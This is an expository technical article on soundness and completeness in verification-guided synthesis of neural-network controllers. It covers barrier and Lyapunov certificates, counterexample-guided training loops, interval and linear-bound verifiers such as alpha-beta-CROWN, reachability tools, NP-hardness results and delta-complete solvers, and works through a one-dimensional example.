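# Soundness and completeness in verification-guided synthesis of neural controllers

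## Neural controllers and the loop that trains and checks them

Verification-guided synthesis is a way of building controllers for physical systems such as robots, vehicles and power grids. A training algorithm produces a neural network that controls the system. A formal verifier then tries to prove that the controlled system meets a stated requirement, and if the proof fails, training resumes with new data. The run ends when the verifier succeeds or a preset limit is reached. Most of these methods are sound, meaning that any controller they return meets the requirement. Most are also incomplete, meaning that they may return nothing even when a suitable controller exists.

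### The controlled system

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the inputs still to come, fixes its future. For a pendulum these are the angle and the angular velocity. The control input u is the quantity an engineer can set, such as the torque of a motor. The dynamics f are the rule that turns a state and an input into the next state. In discrete time, with a clock that ticks t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the system is

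x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)).

A controller is a function π from states to inputs, here a neural network. Substituting u(t) = π(x(t)) into the dynamics gives the closed loop, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write as a single map g(x) = f(x, π(x)) in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The closed loop has no free input, so the starting state determines the whole trajectory. A common shorthand is x⁺ = g(x), where x⁺ is the state one step later. Much of the literature works in continuous time, where f gives the rate of change of the state and the formulas contain derivatives, but the logic is the same.

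### Safety, reach-avoid and stability

A specification is a formal requirement on the closed loop over a stated set of states. A safety specification uses two disjoint sets, the initial states I and the unsafe states U. The closed loop is safe if every trajectory x(t) that starts in I stays outside U at every time t.

Reach-avoid adds a goal set G. From every starting state in I, the trajectory x must reach G at some time T without entering the unsafe set U on the way. Definitions differ on whether the trajectory must also avoid U after T, so two proofs of "reach-avoid" may establish different properties. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2025), in *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models*, require nothing after T, and they point out that the trajectory may then leave G and enter U. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*,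 fix a final time and require the trajectory to avoid U until then, even after it has reached G.

An equilibrium is a state where the closed loop stays if it starts there, and we can shift coordinates to place it at 0. Stability requires trajectories that start near 0 to remain near it and converge to it. The region of attraction is the set of starting states whose trajectories converge to 0, and a useful stability specification includes a set of states that must lie inside this region.

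### Barrier and Lyapunov conditions

Checking any of these specifications directly would mean following infinitely many trajectories, some of them forever. A certificate avoids this. It is a function on the states that must satisfy conditions that involve only one step of the system at a time and together imply the specification.

For safety the certificate is a barrier function B with

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in I,
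- B(x) > 0 for every x in U,
- B(g(x)) ≤ B(x) for every x with B(x) ≤ 0.

These conditions imply safety because B starts at or below zero and cannot rise from there, while every unsafe state has B above zero. The third condition is stricter than necessary. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) relax it in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, allowing B to rise by a bounded amount for a few steps provided it has come back down after k steps. In continuous time, Edwards and colleagues require the derivative of B along the dynamics to be negative wherever B(x) = 0, which stops trajectories from crossing that boundary outwards.

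For stability the certificate is a Lyapunov function V. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, compares it to stored energy, lowest at the equilibrium and draining away along every trajectory. On a region S around 0 that no trajectory leaves, the discrete-time conditions are

- V(0) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in S,
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) for every x in S, with a fixed κ between 0 and 1.

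They imply convergence. V loses at least the fraction κ of its value at each step, so it tends to 0. Because V is continuous and the region is bounded, the state must then tend to 0 too.

Proving that no trajectory leaves the region takes more than a decrease in V, since the state could jump to a place where the decrease was never checked. Li and colleagues therefore choose a box D around the equilibrium and a level ρ. For every x in D, the verifier must establish either that V(x) ≥ ρ, or that V decreases as required and the next state g(x) is still in D. No trajectory can then leave the set of states in D with V below ρ, because the next state from any of them is also in D and has a lower V.

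Reach-avoid certificates combine the two ideas. In the continuous-time version of Edwards and colleagues, the function is at most zero on the initial set and positive on the border of the safe region, and it decreases at some minimum rate wherever it is not positive, until the system reaches the goal. The system cannot reach the border because the function never becomes positive along its path, and it must eventually reach the goal because the function is bounded below and cannot decrease forever.

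These implications hold in only one direction. If a particular B or V violates its conditions, the controller may still meet its specification, and a different function may prove that it does.

### An example small enough to check by hand

Take a system with one state variable and one input,

x⁺ = 1.5x + u,

and require that every x in [−1, 1] has x⁺ in [−1, 1]. With u = 0 the state grows by half at each step and soon leaves the interval. The requirement is a safety specification in which the interval is the initial set and everything outside it is unsafe: if one step never leads out, no number of steps does. It already concerns a single step, so the example needs no separate certificate.

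The controller is a very small network,

u = w1·ReLU(a1·x) + w2·ReLU(a2·x),

where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. Its four weights a1, a2, w1 and w2 are the only things training can change, and the functions they can produce make up the controller class.

This class contains a correct controller, with a1 = 1, a2 = −1, w1 = −1.5 and w2 = 1.5. For x ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs x and the second outputs 0, so u = −1.5x. For x < 0, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so u = 1.5·(−x) = −1.5x. The network therefore computes u = −1.5x everywhere, so x⁺ = 0 from every state.

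Many other controllers also meet the requirement. The weights w1 = k and w2 = −k, with a1 and a2 as before, produce the linear controller u = kx for any gain k. The closed loop is then x⁺ = (1.5 + k)x. Since |x| can be as large as 1, the requirement holds exactly when |1.5 + k| ≤ 1, that is, when −2.5 ≤ k ≤ −0.5. A procedure that searches this class and returns nothing has missed all of these correct controllers.

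### One round after another

The usual search procedure is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. Abate credits it to Solar-Lezama and colleagues, who introduced it in 2006 for completing partly written programs. For neural controllers, it works as follows.

1. The learner draws initial weights at random and samples a finite set of states.
2. It trains by gradient descent on a loss that measures how badly the candidate breaks the required conditions at the sampled states.
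3. The verifier checks the candidate over all states in the specified region and returns verified, refuted or unknown.
4. If the verifier finds a counterexample, a state at which a condition fails, the learner adds it to the data and returns to step 2.

A candidate usually consists of two networks, the controller and its certificate. Edwards and colleagues train both on one loss. The controller's weights enter that loss through the closed-loop dynamics, so the gradient pushes the controller towards behaviour the certificate can prove.

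Step 3 is needed because training uses finitely many samples, while stability has to hold at every point of a continuous domain. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) treats this mismatch as central to the problem. The verifier addresses it by searching for a violation. For a barrier function B, a violation is an initial state where B is above zero, an unsafe state where B is at or below zero, or a state where the step condition fails. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, can run this search without reformulating the problem. If it proves that no such state exists, the conditions hold everywhere.

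In the small example, suppose the sampled states are −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and the random initial weights are a1 = 1, a2 = −1, w1 = −0.3 and w2 = 0.3. The controller is then u = −0.3x, and the closed loop is x⁺ = 1.2x. The outermost samples move to ±0.96, still inside the interval, so the loss is zero and training leaves the weights unchanged. The verifier still refutes the candidate, because x = 1 moves to 1.2, outside the interval.

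The learner adds x = 1 to the data. At that state the second ReLU outputs zero, so only the first pair of weights receives a gradient, and training lowers the slope for positive x to, say, −0.6. The slope for negative x is still −0.3, so the verifier now returns x = −1, which moves to −1.2. After another round of training, both slopes are −0.6, the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.9x, and the verifier returns "verified".

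In practice, most of these steps are more elaborate. One counterexample carries little information in a space of several dimensions, so Edwards and colleagues add random points around it and also follow the gradient to states where the violation is worse. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) finds its training counterexamples by gradient ascent on the violation from random starting states, which takes less computation than calling a solver. *PolarNet* (2026) summarises the common scheme as one in which the controller counts as stable once no counterexample can be found. That inference is valid if the search covered every state, as a solver's proof does. A gradient search can miss counterexamples, so finding none doesn't prove that the controller is stable.

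*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) reports that training a controller and its certificate jointly from random weights often fails to converge. Its method first trains the controller to imitate a standard linear design, then fits the certificate to that controller, and finally trains the two together.

A run ends when the verifier returns "verified" and the procedure outputs the candidate, or when the run hits a limit. Wooding and colleagues let the user stop the loop by hand. *Neural-NPV Control* takes a maximum number of iterations as an input, and *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) sets a maximum time. Edwards and colleagues generally allow 25 rounds, or 100 where the certificate consists of two functions, and count a run that has not succeeded by then as a failure.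 They need a limit because nothing guarantees that their loop would otherwise end.

### There exist weights such that for all states

Edwards and colleagues write the whole task as one logical statement. With θ for all the weights, X for the set of states and φ for the required conditions, it is

∃θ ∀x ∈ X: φ(θ, x).

In words, there exist weights such that the conditions hold at every state. For the small example: there exist a1, a2, w1 and w2 such that for every x in [−1, 1],

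|1.5x + w1·ReLU(a1·x) + w2·ReLU(a2·x)| ≤ 1.

The loop splits this statement at the second quantifier. The learner handles "there exist" by proposing one θ, and during training it replaces "for all states" with "for the states in the data". The verifier handles "for all" by holding θ fixed and searching for an x at which φ(θ, x) is false.

The verifier checks the conditions at every state for one candidate at a time, and no part of the loop covers all candidates. Showing that the class contains no correct controller would require a proof that, for every choice of weights θ, the conditions fail at some state. A "refuted" verdict proves this for only one θ. Adding the counterexample to the data is useful because it also rules out every other θ that fails at the same state, but the remaining weights may still include a correct controller.

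### Random training and random dynamics

Randomness enters the loop through the initial weights and the sampled states. Edwards and colleagues run each experiment ten times, with new initial weights and a new dataset each time. Once training stops, the weights are fixed, so the closed loop of the small example is deterministic.

Randomness can also come from the physical system, which control engineers call the plant. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) studies dynamics of the form x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), ω(t)), where ω(t) is a disturbance drawn afresh at every step. If the small example includes normally distributed noise, so that x⁺ = 1.5x + u + ω, no controller can keep the state in [−1, 1] with certainty, because a large enough ω is always possible. The specification must therefore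 change, for example to require that the system stay safe with probability at least p from every initial state. The certificate for this kind of safety is a function that is at most 1 on the initial states, is at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set and does not rise on average as the system runs, which caps the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state at 1 − p. *VeRecycle* (2025) also works with probabilistic reach-avoid specifications. In these results, p concerns the effect of noise while the controller is running, not the chance that training succeeds.

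Sampling can weaken a guarantee when no verifier checks the result. Rickard and colleagues train a certificate on finitely many trajectories with random starting points, then bound the probability that it fails on a new trajectory. Their guarantee is statistical because it is based only on the sample.

### Four questions

Soundness and completeness are each a question about the verifier and also a question about the whole procedure, learner included.

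| | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Is every candidate with the verdict "verified" correct? | Given enough time, does the verifier reach the right verdict on every candidate? |
| Whole procedure | Does every controller it returns meet the specification? | Does it return a correct controller whenever the class contains one? |

A synthesis loop can be incomplete even when its verifier is sound and complete. *Hyperlyve* (2026) places such a verifier inside a counterexample-guided loop that trains Lyapunov functions. This keeps false counterexamples out of the training data, and the loop stops as soon as it finds a valid function. But the verifier can only check the candidates that gradient descent produces. Edwards and colleagues describe their method as sound but not complete. If it finds a certificate, the property holds, but they draw no conclusion about the system if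 it finds none.

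## Sound verifiers and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it returns "verified" only for correct candidates. It is complete if, given enough time, it returns "verified" for every correct candidate and "refuted" for every incorrect one. Completeness requires both conditions because a program that always printed "verified" would satisfy the first.

Here, a candidate is correct if it satisfies the conditions the verifier checks. If the candidate includes a certificate, these are the certificate's conditions, so "refuted" applies to the controller and certificate together, not to the controller alone.

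### What each verdict proves

A complete verifier that always runs to the end is also sound, because it returns "refuted" for every incorrect candidate and so never returns "verified" for one. A verifier that can stop early may be complete without being sound. For example, a program might search exhaustively for counterexamples but print "verified" if time runs out first. It is complete because all its answers are right given enough time, but an early "verified" can be false. The column "Complete, not sound" describes such a program. The last column describes a verifier that reports a timeout when its time runs out.

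| Verdict | Sound, not complete | Complete, not sound | Sound and complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The candidate is correct | Nothing, unless the search finished | The candidate is correct |
| Refuted | Nothing until the counterexample passes a check, since it may be spurious | Nothing until the counterexample passes a check, unless the search finished | The candidate is incorrect |
| Unknown | Nothing, and more time may not help | Nothing, but enough time would bring the right verdict | Nothing, but enough time would bring the right verdict |
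| Timeout | Nothing, and a longer run may end in "unknown" | Nothing, but a long enough run would settle it | Nothing, but a long enough run would settle it |

Checking a counterexample takes one short calculation, which evaluates the controller and the dynamics at that state and tests whether a condition fails. A "verified" result covers infinitely many states and cannot be checked this way, so its value depends on how the verifier reached it.

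The scoring in the field's annual competition reflects this difference. Under the rules described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, gets nothing for an "unknown", a timeout or a crash, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, which cancels fifteen correct ones. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample.

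Soundness alone is cheap. A program that returns "unknown" for every candidate is sound, since it never returns a false "verified".

By contrast, a simulator that tests random states finds only real violations, but it can't prove that a controller is correct. In the small example, the controller u = −0.499x gives x⁺ = 1.001x, which leaves [−1, 1] only from states within about 0.001 of either end. A thousand states drawn uniformly from the interval have about a 37% chance of all missing those regions. More draws would be more likely to find this fault but could still miss a smaller one. The simulator is sound only if it returns "unknown" whenever it finds no violation.

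SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, samples a network's outputs, refines the extreme values by optimisation, and reports a property as proved if the resulting range excludes a violation. The range comes only from points the tool has tried, so the true range may be wider, and the tool's own description calls these verdicts unsound. Ladner and colleagues nevertheless credit it with 559 correct results, including 204 properties it reported as proved, against two that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. When an unsound verifier is right this often, its "verified" verdict is good evidence that a property holds, but not a proof.

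*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) uses "sound" in another sense. It defines a satisfaction function that is negative exactly at the inputs where a network breaks its specification, so the network is correct if the function's minimum is zero or more. The function's value at any input is an upper bound on this minimum, and if the value is negative, that input is a counterexample. The paper calls a search sound if its upper bounds are valid, and complete if it finds a counterexample whenever one exists. By this definition the random simulator is sound, because the violations it reports are real. The paper calls a sound but incomplete search a falsifier and reserves "verifier" for a search that is both sound and complete.

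The two vocabularies are easy to confuse because their terms are nearly reversed. A search that ends without a counterexample proves the candidate correct only if the search was complete, so completeness of the search in one vocabulary makes the verdict "verified" sound in the other.

### How a correct controller gets the verdict "unknown"

Most verifiers are sound because they over-approximate. They compute a set that contains every value the closed loop can produce, then check that the whole set is acceptable. The simplest way to compute such a set is interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper bound for each quantity.

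The controller u = −1.5x from the small example moves every state to 0. For x in [−1, 1], the term 1.5x lies in [−1.5, 1.5], and so does u. Adding the two intervals puts x⁺ in [−3, 3]. This interval is not inside [−1, 1], so the verdict is "unknown", although the controller is correct. "Refuted" would be wrong, because no state leaves [−1, 1].

The cause is lost dependency, since interval arithmetic keeps the range of each term but ignores that both depend on the same x. For x⁺ to equal 3, 1.5x and u would both have to equal 1.5, but 1.5x does so only at x = 1 and u only at x = −1.

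Smaller boxes reduce the loss, since x can vary less within each one. Three boxes of width 2/3 are enough:

| x | 1.5x | u = −1.5x | Bound on x⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, −1/3] | [−1.5, −0.5] | [0.5, 1.5] | [−1, 1] |
| [−1/3, 1/3] | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1, 1] |
| [1/3, 1] | [0.5, 1.5] | [−1.5, −0.5] | [−1, 1] |

The boxes cover the whole interval and every bound is acceptable, so the verifier now returns "verified". A box of width w gives the bound [−1.5w, 1.5w], so the error shrinks in proportion to w.

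Branch-and-bound automates this. The program computes a bound on a box and discards the box if the bound proves the condition there. Otherwise it splits the box and tries again on the parts. In this example, if it splits boxes in half, it fails on the full interval and on both boxes of width 1, where the bound is [−1.5, 1.5]. It succeeds on all four boxes of width 1/2.

Splitting doesn't always let the program verify a correct controller. With u = −0.5x the closed loop is x⁺ = x, which just meets the requirement. On the box [1 − w, 1], the largest value of 1.5x is 1.5 and the largest value of u is −0.5(1 − w), so the upper bound on x⁺ is 1 + 0.5w. This bound exceeds 1 however small the box is, so the program never stops splitting. Branch-and-bound with interval arithmetic is sound, but not complete for controllers that meet their requirement with no margin.

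### Exact solvers for ReLU networks

ReLU networks avoid this problem because each ReLU has only two modes, outputting 0 or passing its input through. Once a solver fixes the mode of every ReLU, the network is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant). The search for a counterexample then becomes a set of linear inequalities, and the solver can check exactly whether those inequalities have a solution. N ReLUs have at most 2^N combinations of modes, so the search must end.

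The small network has two ReLUs and so four combinations, two of which occur only at x = 0. With u = −0.5x, the closed loop is x⁺ = x in every case, and the solver can confirm that x never exceeds 1 on [−1, 1]. It therefore verifies the borderline controller that interval arithmetic could not verify.

A mixed-integer solver represents the two modes with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If the input z lies between ℓ < 0 and h > 0, the output y = ReLU(z) satisfies

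y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ h·a, y ≤ z − ℓ(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and a = 0 forces y = 0. The solver looks for values of all the variables that break a required condition, and if it proves there are none, the candidate is correct. SMT solvers reach the same result through case analysis, using some modes to rule out others.

These methods are both sound and complete when the dynamics and the certificate are also piecewise linear. Complete verifiers can exist for some other functions, but not all. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) lists the safety check as decidable for piecewise polynomial networks, including ReLU networks, but not for the wider class that includes sigmoid networks. For that wider class, solvers like dReal are complete up to a numerical tolerance δ.

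SMT and mixed-integer encodings are slow. Li and colleagues report that they scale poorly, partly because they make little use of graphics processors, and that the mixed-integer ones suit only relatively shallow piecewise-linear networks.

### Linear bounds with branch-and-bound

Linear bound propagation keeps some of the dependency that intervals lose. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input z can range from ℓ < 0 to h > 0, then

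αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − ℓ)/(h − ℓ)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The verifier substitutes these lines backwards through the network until it has a bound that is linear in the state x.

For u = −1.5x, the closed loop written out with its ReLUs is

x⁺ = 1.5x − 1.5·ReLU(x) + 1.5·ReLU(−x).

An upper bound on x⁺ needs a lower bound on ReLU(x), which is αx, and an upper bound on ReLU(−x), which is (1 − x)/2 on this interval. Substituting both gives

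x⁺ ≤ 0.75 + (0.75 − 1.5α)x.

With α = 1/2 the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.75. By symmetry x⁺ is at least −0.75, so a single pass over the whole interval verifies the controller, with no splitting. With α = 0 or α = 1 the bound is 1.5 and the verifier returns "unknown". Every slope in the allowed range gives a valid bound, so a poor choice loosens the bound but doesn't make the verifier unsound.

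α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier of this type as of 2026, tunes these slopes by gradient ascent. This is the α in its name, and the β refers to its way of including the fixed mode of a ReLU in the bounds after a split. Li and colleagues describe how it usually runs on control problems. It begins with a gradient search for counterexamples. If that finds nothing, it makes one pass of bound propagation over the whole region, and if the bounds are too loose, it starts branch-and-bound, searching for counterexamples inside the smaller boxes as it goes. It can split a box along its longest side, or along the coordinate where the slope of the linear bound times the width of the box is greatest. A graphics processor handles tens of thousands of boxes at once. If the time budget runs out first, the result is inconclusive.

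Li and colleagues call the branch-and-bound stage a complete verifier, but this needs a qualification for general nonlinear conditions. The stage proves that some function F is strictly positive on a region. If F stays above a fixed positive number, the stage can prove this using sufficiently small boxes, but if F is zero at some point, the proof fails on every box containing that point. In Lyapunov conditions this happens at the equilibrium, where V is at its minimum and cannot decrease further, and Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance there.

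The regular track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN came first with 3,164 correct results (1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples) and one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. It gave no answer on the remaining instances, about 200. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had 3,108 correct results and no incorrect ones. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

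A simple entrant, SuperSimple, helps to show what branch-and-bound contributes. It runs a gradient search and then linear bound propagation, using the same library as α,β-CROWN, but never splits anything. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but proved only 544 properties to the winner's 1,982. The comparison is rough, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and took part in fewer benchmarks. Still, simple methods find most of the counterexamples, and the winner's additional techniques mainly prove properties that would otherwise be left "unknown".

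Two of the competition's benchmarks come from control. One requires 80 proofs about the stability of a flying quadrotor with six state variables, and the other has 12 instances that check neural safety certificates for systems with two to six state variables. The quadrotor benchmark replaces the real dynamics with a small ReLU network to keep the whole problem piecewise linear, so its proofs apply to the network's approximation of the dynamics rather than to the real dynamics.

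### Reachable sets

Another family of verifiers follows the system forward in time. Starting from the set of initial states, the verifier computes a set that contains every possible next state, then repeats this step on each new set until a chosen final time. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the closed loop is safe up to that time. If one does, the overlap may contain only states the system can never reach, so the verifier returns "unknown".

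The excess can grow with every step. With the controller u = −1.5x, interval arithmetic expands [−1, 1] to [−3, 3] after one step, [−9, 9] after two, and [−3^t, 3^t] after t, while the real system's state is 0. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) describes this problem, known as the wrapping effect, in tools that bound the controller and the physical system separately and pass the results back and forth. Other set shapes lose less precision. The tool NNV uses star sets, which can represent the outputs of a ReLU network exactly. It can compute exact reachable sets when the plant is linear, but has to over-approximate them when the plant is nonlinear.

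Even an exact reachable set gives a guarantee only for a limited time, whereas a certificate's guarantee has no time limit. Teuber and colleagues point out that reachability guarantees usually cover seconds, but an adaptive cruise control must be safe however long the trip lasts.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the accumulated error by treating the whole run, from initial state to final time, as one function φ of the initial state. Their tool, DeepNNC, relies on a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that φ never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Suppose the tool has evaluated φ at two points a and b. In between, φ cannot fall below

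R = (φ(a) + φ(b))/2 − L(b − a)/2,

because it would have to drop from one end and climb back to the other faster than L allows. DeepNNC computes R for every interval between evaluated points, picks the interval with the lowest value, evaluates φ at a new point inside it, and repeats.

In the small example, take the closed loop x⁺ = 0.9x with L = 1.2. At the endpoints, φ(−1) = −0.9 and φ(1) = 0.9, so R = −1.2, which is too low to prove that x⁺ stays above −1. The method next evaluates x = −0.75, where φ = −0.675. Both new intervals have R = −0.9375, which is above −1 and therefore proves the lower half of the requirement.

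The first bound, −1.2, was loose but valid. Every later bound is also valid, and further evaluations only tighten it, so Zhang and colleagues can prove that the method is sound no matter when someone interrupts it. The method stops when its bound is within a chosen error ε of the best value found, so it may never prove that a controller is safe if the safety margin is smaller than ε. It is complete only in the limit as ε tends to 0, when the estimated set shrinks to the true one.

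The soundness proof assumes that L is large enough, but DeepNNC does not guarantee this. It estimates L by multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring evaluated points by a factor greater than 1. A narrow dip between two points would make this estimate too small, and the computed lower bound could then lie above the true minimum. DeepNNC's verdicts therefore depend on the sampled slopes being representative. In experiments, DeepNNC took less than four seconds on each of six benchmark systems and was on average 37 times faster than the tool Sherlock.

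### Exact checks after an approximation

Approximation and exact solving can also work together. Conditions on a physical system are often polynomial. Braking distance, for instance, grows with the square of the speed. The fast verifiers for ReLU networks mostly accept only linear conditions, and an SMT solver is too slow to handle the polynomials and the whole network together. Teuber and colleagues combined the two approaches in Mosaic, a complete verifier.

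Mosaic divides the inputs into regions according to which parts of the specification apply, and replaces each polynomial condition with a piecewise-linear approximation that misses no violation. It then uses nnenum, a complete verifier for linear conditions, to look for counterexamples. Some of these will be spurious because the approximation is stricter than the real condition.

Mosaic filters out spurious counterexamples by using the fact that a ReLU network is affine as long as no ReLU changes its mode. Each counterexample therefore lies in a region where one affine function can replace the network. An SMT solver checks the original polynomial condition on that region, with only the network's inputs as unknowns. If the condition holds there, Mosaic discards the region. If it fails, the counterexample is real. Because nnenum can list all such regions, Mosaic returns "unsafe" if and only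 if some input in the given range violates the specification.

For a network with N ReLUs and I inputs, and a specification with M elementary conditions, the worst-case running time is on the order of 2^(M + N + 2^I). Encoding the whole problem for an exact solver would take 2^(M + 2^(N + I)). The first bound is doubly exponential only in the number of inputs, which is usually small for a controller.

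Teuber and colleagues studied neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance that advise a pilot to climb, descend or hold back. There was one network for each previous advisory, each with 270 ReLUs. For encounters with an aircraft in level flight, they checked the networks against a flight rule already proved safe over unlimited time. They proved the network that follows a "do not climb" advisory safe in 0.35 hours, but this required the exact SMT check because the approximation alone produced spurious counterexamples. The network for "do not descend" was also safe. The other six were unsafe, and Mosaic listed all their counterexample regions in about four to five and a half hours per network, finding 49,428 regions for one of them. In one encounter, the network reverses an earlier instruction to climb, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later.

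### The price of completeness

The exponents in Mosaic's running time reflect the difficulty of the verification problem itself. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the 2017 Reluplex paper proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, by a reduction from 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes it true. The reduction turns each formula into a network that has a counterexample exactly when such an assignment exists, so a fast method that finds a counterexample whenever there is one would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The 2026 competition included 100 instances made this way, half from formulas with a solution and half from formulas without.

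Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, and any counterexample is a short proof that one does. The complementary problem, deciding whether the condition holds at every state, is coNP-complete, and nobody knows a form of proof for it that is always short.

The older reductions use one neuron per logical variable, which left open whether the problem might be easier for very narrow networks. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, proved that it is still NP-complete for networks with four neurons per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. Their construction encodes all the true and false values in the digits of that input, and later layers read the digits and test the formula. The problem is easy with one neuron per layer, and its difficulty with two or three is unknown.

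*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) confirms the hardness at width four and also shows that applying one such network repeatedly is Turing complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation. A closed loop whose dynamics and controller are both ReLU networks is an iteration of this kind, so no algorithm can decide, for every such loop, whether a trajectory will ever reach a given set. Certificates avoid this barrier by reducing the question to a single step, which is NP-hard but decidable for ReLU networks, although someone has to find a certificate first.

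Unless P = NP, a verifier designer has to choose between completeness and a guarantee of polynomial running time. The known complete verifiers take exponential time in the worst case, while an incomplete one can replace the exact problem with a relaxation that is solvable in polynomial time. The worst case depends heavily on the number of network inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives an upper bound of order n^((ℓ − 1)d) on the number of linear regions of a network with ℓ layers, n neurons per hidden layer and d inputs. For three layers and 50 neurons per hidden layer, this is about 6 million with two inputs, as for a pendulum, and about 2 × 10^20 with six. Real networks usually have far fewer regions, and a good verifier rules out many of them at once, but the growth explains why complete methods do best on systems with few state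 variables.

With a time limit, a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It timed out on 2,994 properties, about 5%. On the worst of the six networks, the rate was 14%. A synthesis loop calls its verifier in every round and can seldom spend even 1,000 seconds on each candidate, so it may abandon a correct controller because the proof took too long.

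## Verifiers that are complete up to a numerical tolerance

Giving a verifier more time helps only if it would eventually reach the correct answer. Exact solvers for ReLU networks eventually do, but a pendulum's dynamics contain a sine, and many controllers and certificates use tanh, a smooth activation function built from exponentials. For conditions with such terms, exact completeness is either impossible or beyond known algorithms.

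### Sine and exponential terms

In 1948, Alfred Tarski published a proof that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. This is no longer true if statements can also use the sine function. Sine is zero at evenly spaced points, so a formula can use it to pick out the whole numbers and then encode equations in whole numbers, which no algorithm can solve in general. No algorithm can therefore always tell whether a formula with sine has a solution, and *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) starts from this problem.

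The encoding needs infinitely many zeros, so its variables must be unbounded. Controllers usually have to work only on a bounded region, and Gao and colleagues left open whether the bounded problem with sine is also undecidable. They did prove the bounded problem undecidable for formulas that may contain any computable number, meaning any number a computer can approximate to any accuracy. Roughly, each program can be given a number a, which is 2^(−t) if the program halts after t steps and 0 if it never halts. Running the program for longer gives more digits of a, but deciding whether a = 0 would settle whether the program ever halts, which no algorithm can do for every program. Numerical methods in general face this obstacle, because computing more digits can show that a number differs from zero but not that it equals zero.

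It is not known whether real arithmetic with the exponential function is decidable, a question from the 1950s called Tarski's exponential function problem. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved that verifying networks with tanh and sigmoid activations is equivalent to this problem, so an algorithm for one would yield an algorithm for the other. They knew of no method guaranteed to finish with a correct answer on such networks. *Verisig* (2018) notes that the problem is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. Hu and colleagues call verification over an unbounded space undecidable for both sine and tanh, but the result of Isac and colleagues leaves the question open for tanh.

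### Weakening a formula by δ

In a companion paper, *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012), Gao, Avigad and Clarke changed the question so that numerical methods can always answer it. They write each constraint in the SMT solver's formula φ as h(x) ≥ 0 or h(x) > 0. For a small positive number δ, the δ-weakening of φ replaces each 0 on the right-hand side with −δ, which makes every constraint slightly easier to satisfy. An equation h(x) = 0 becomes |h(x)| ≤ δ.

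A δ-complete solver always stops with one of two answers:

- "unsatisfiable", which proves that φ has no solution;
- "δ-satisfiable", which proves that the δ-weakening of φ has a solution.

Both statements are true when φ has no solution but its weakening does. The solver may then return either answer, and this freedom makes the problem decidable.

The proof is short for a single constraint h(x) ≥ 0 with a continuous h on a bounded box. The solver uses a grid so fine that h changes by less than δ/4 between any point and the nearest grid point, and it computes h at every grid point with an error below δ/8. If some computed value is above −δ/2, the true value is above −5δ/8, so the weakened constraint has a solution. Otherwise every true value on the grid is at most −3δ/8, so h is at most −δ/8 between grid points and the original constraint has no solution. The proof requires bounded variables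 to keep the grid finite, and it requires δ because the solver can only compute h approximately.

Such a grid would be far too large in practice. The solver dReal, which the same group built on this theory, instead splits boxes and uses interval arithmetic to discard parts that cannot contain a solution. For x = y² with x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4], it can discard every y from 2 upwards, since y² would be at least 4. If a box survives and is narrower than a preset width, the solver returns "δ-satisfiable". Gao and colleagues proved that this method is δ-complete exactly when its pruning step never enlarges a box, discards a solution or keeps a box that interval arithmetic has ruled out. A pruning step that discarded everything would make the solver return "unsatisfiable" for every formula.

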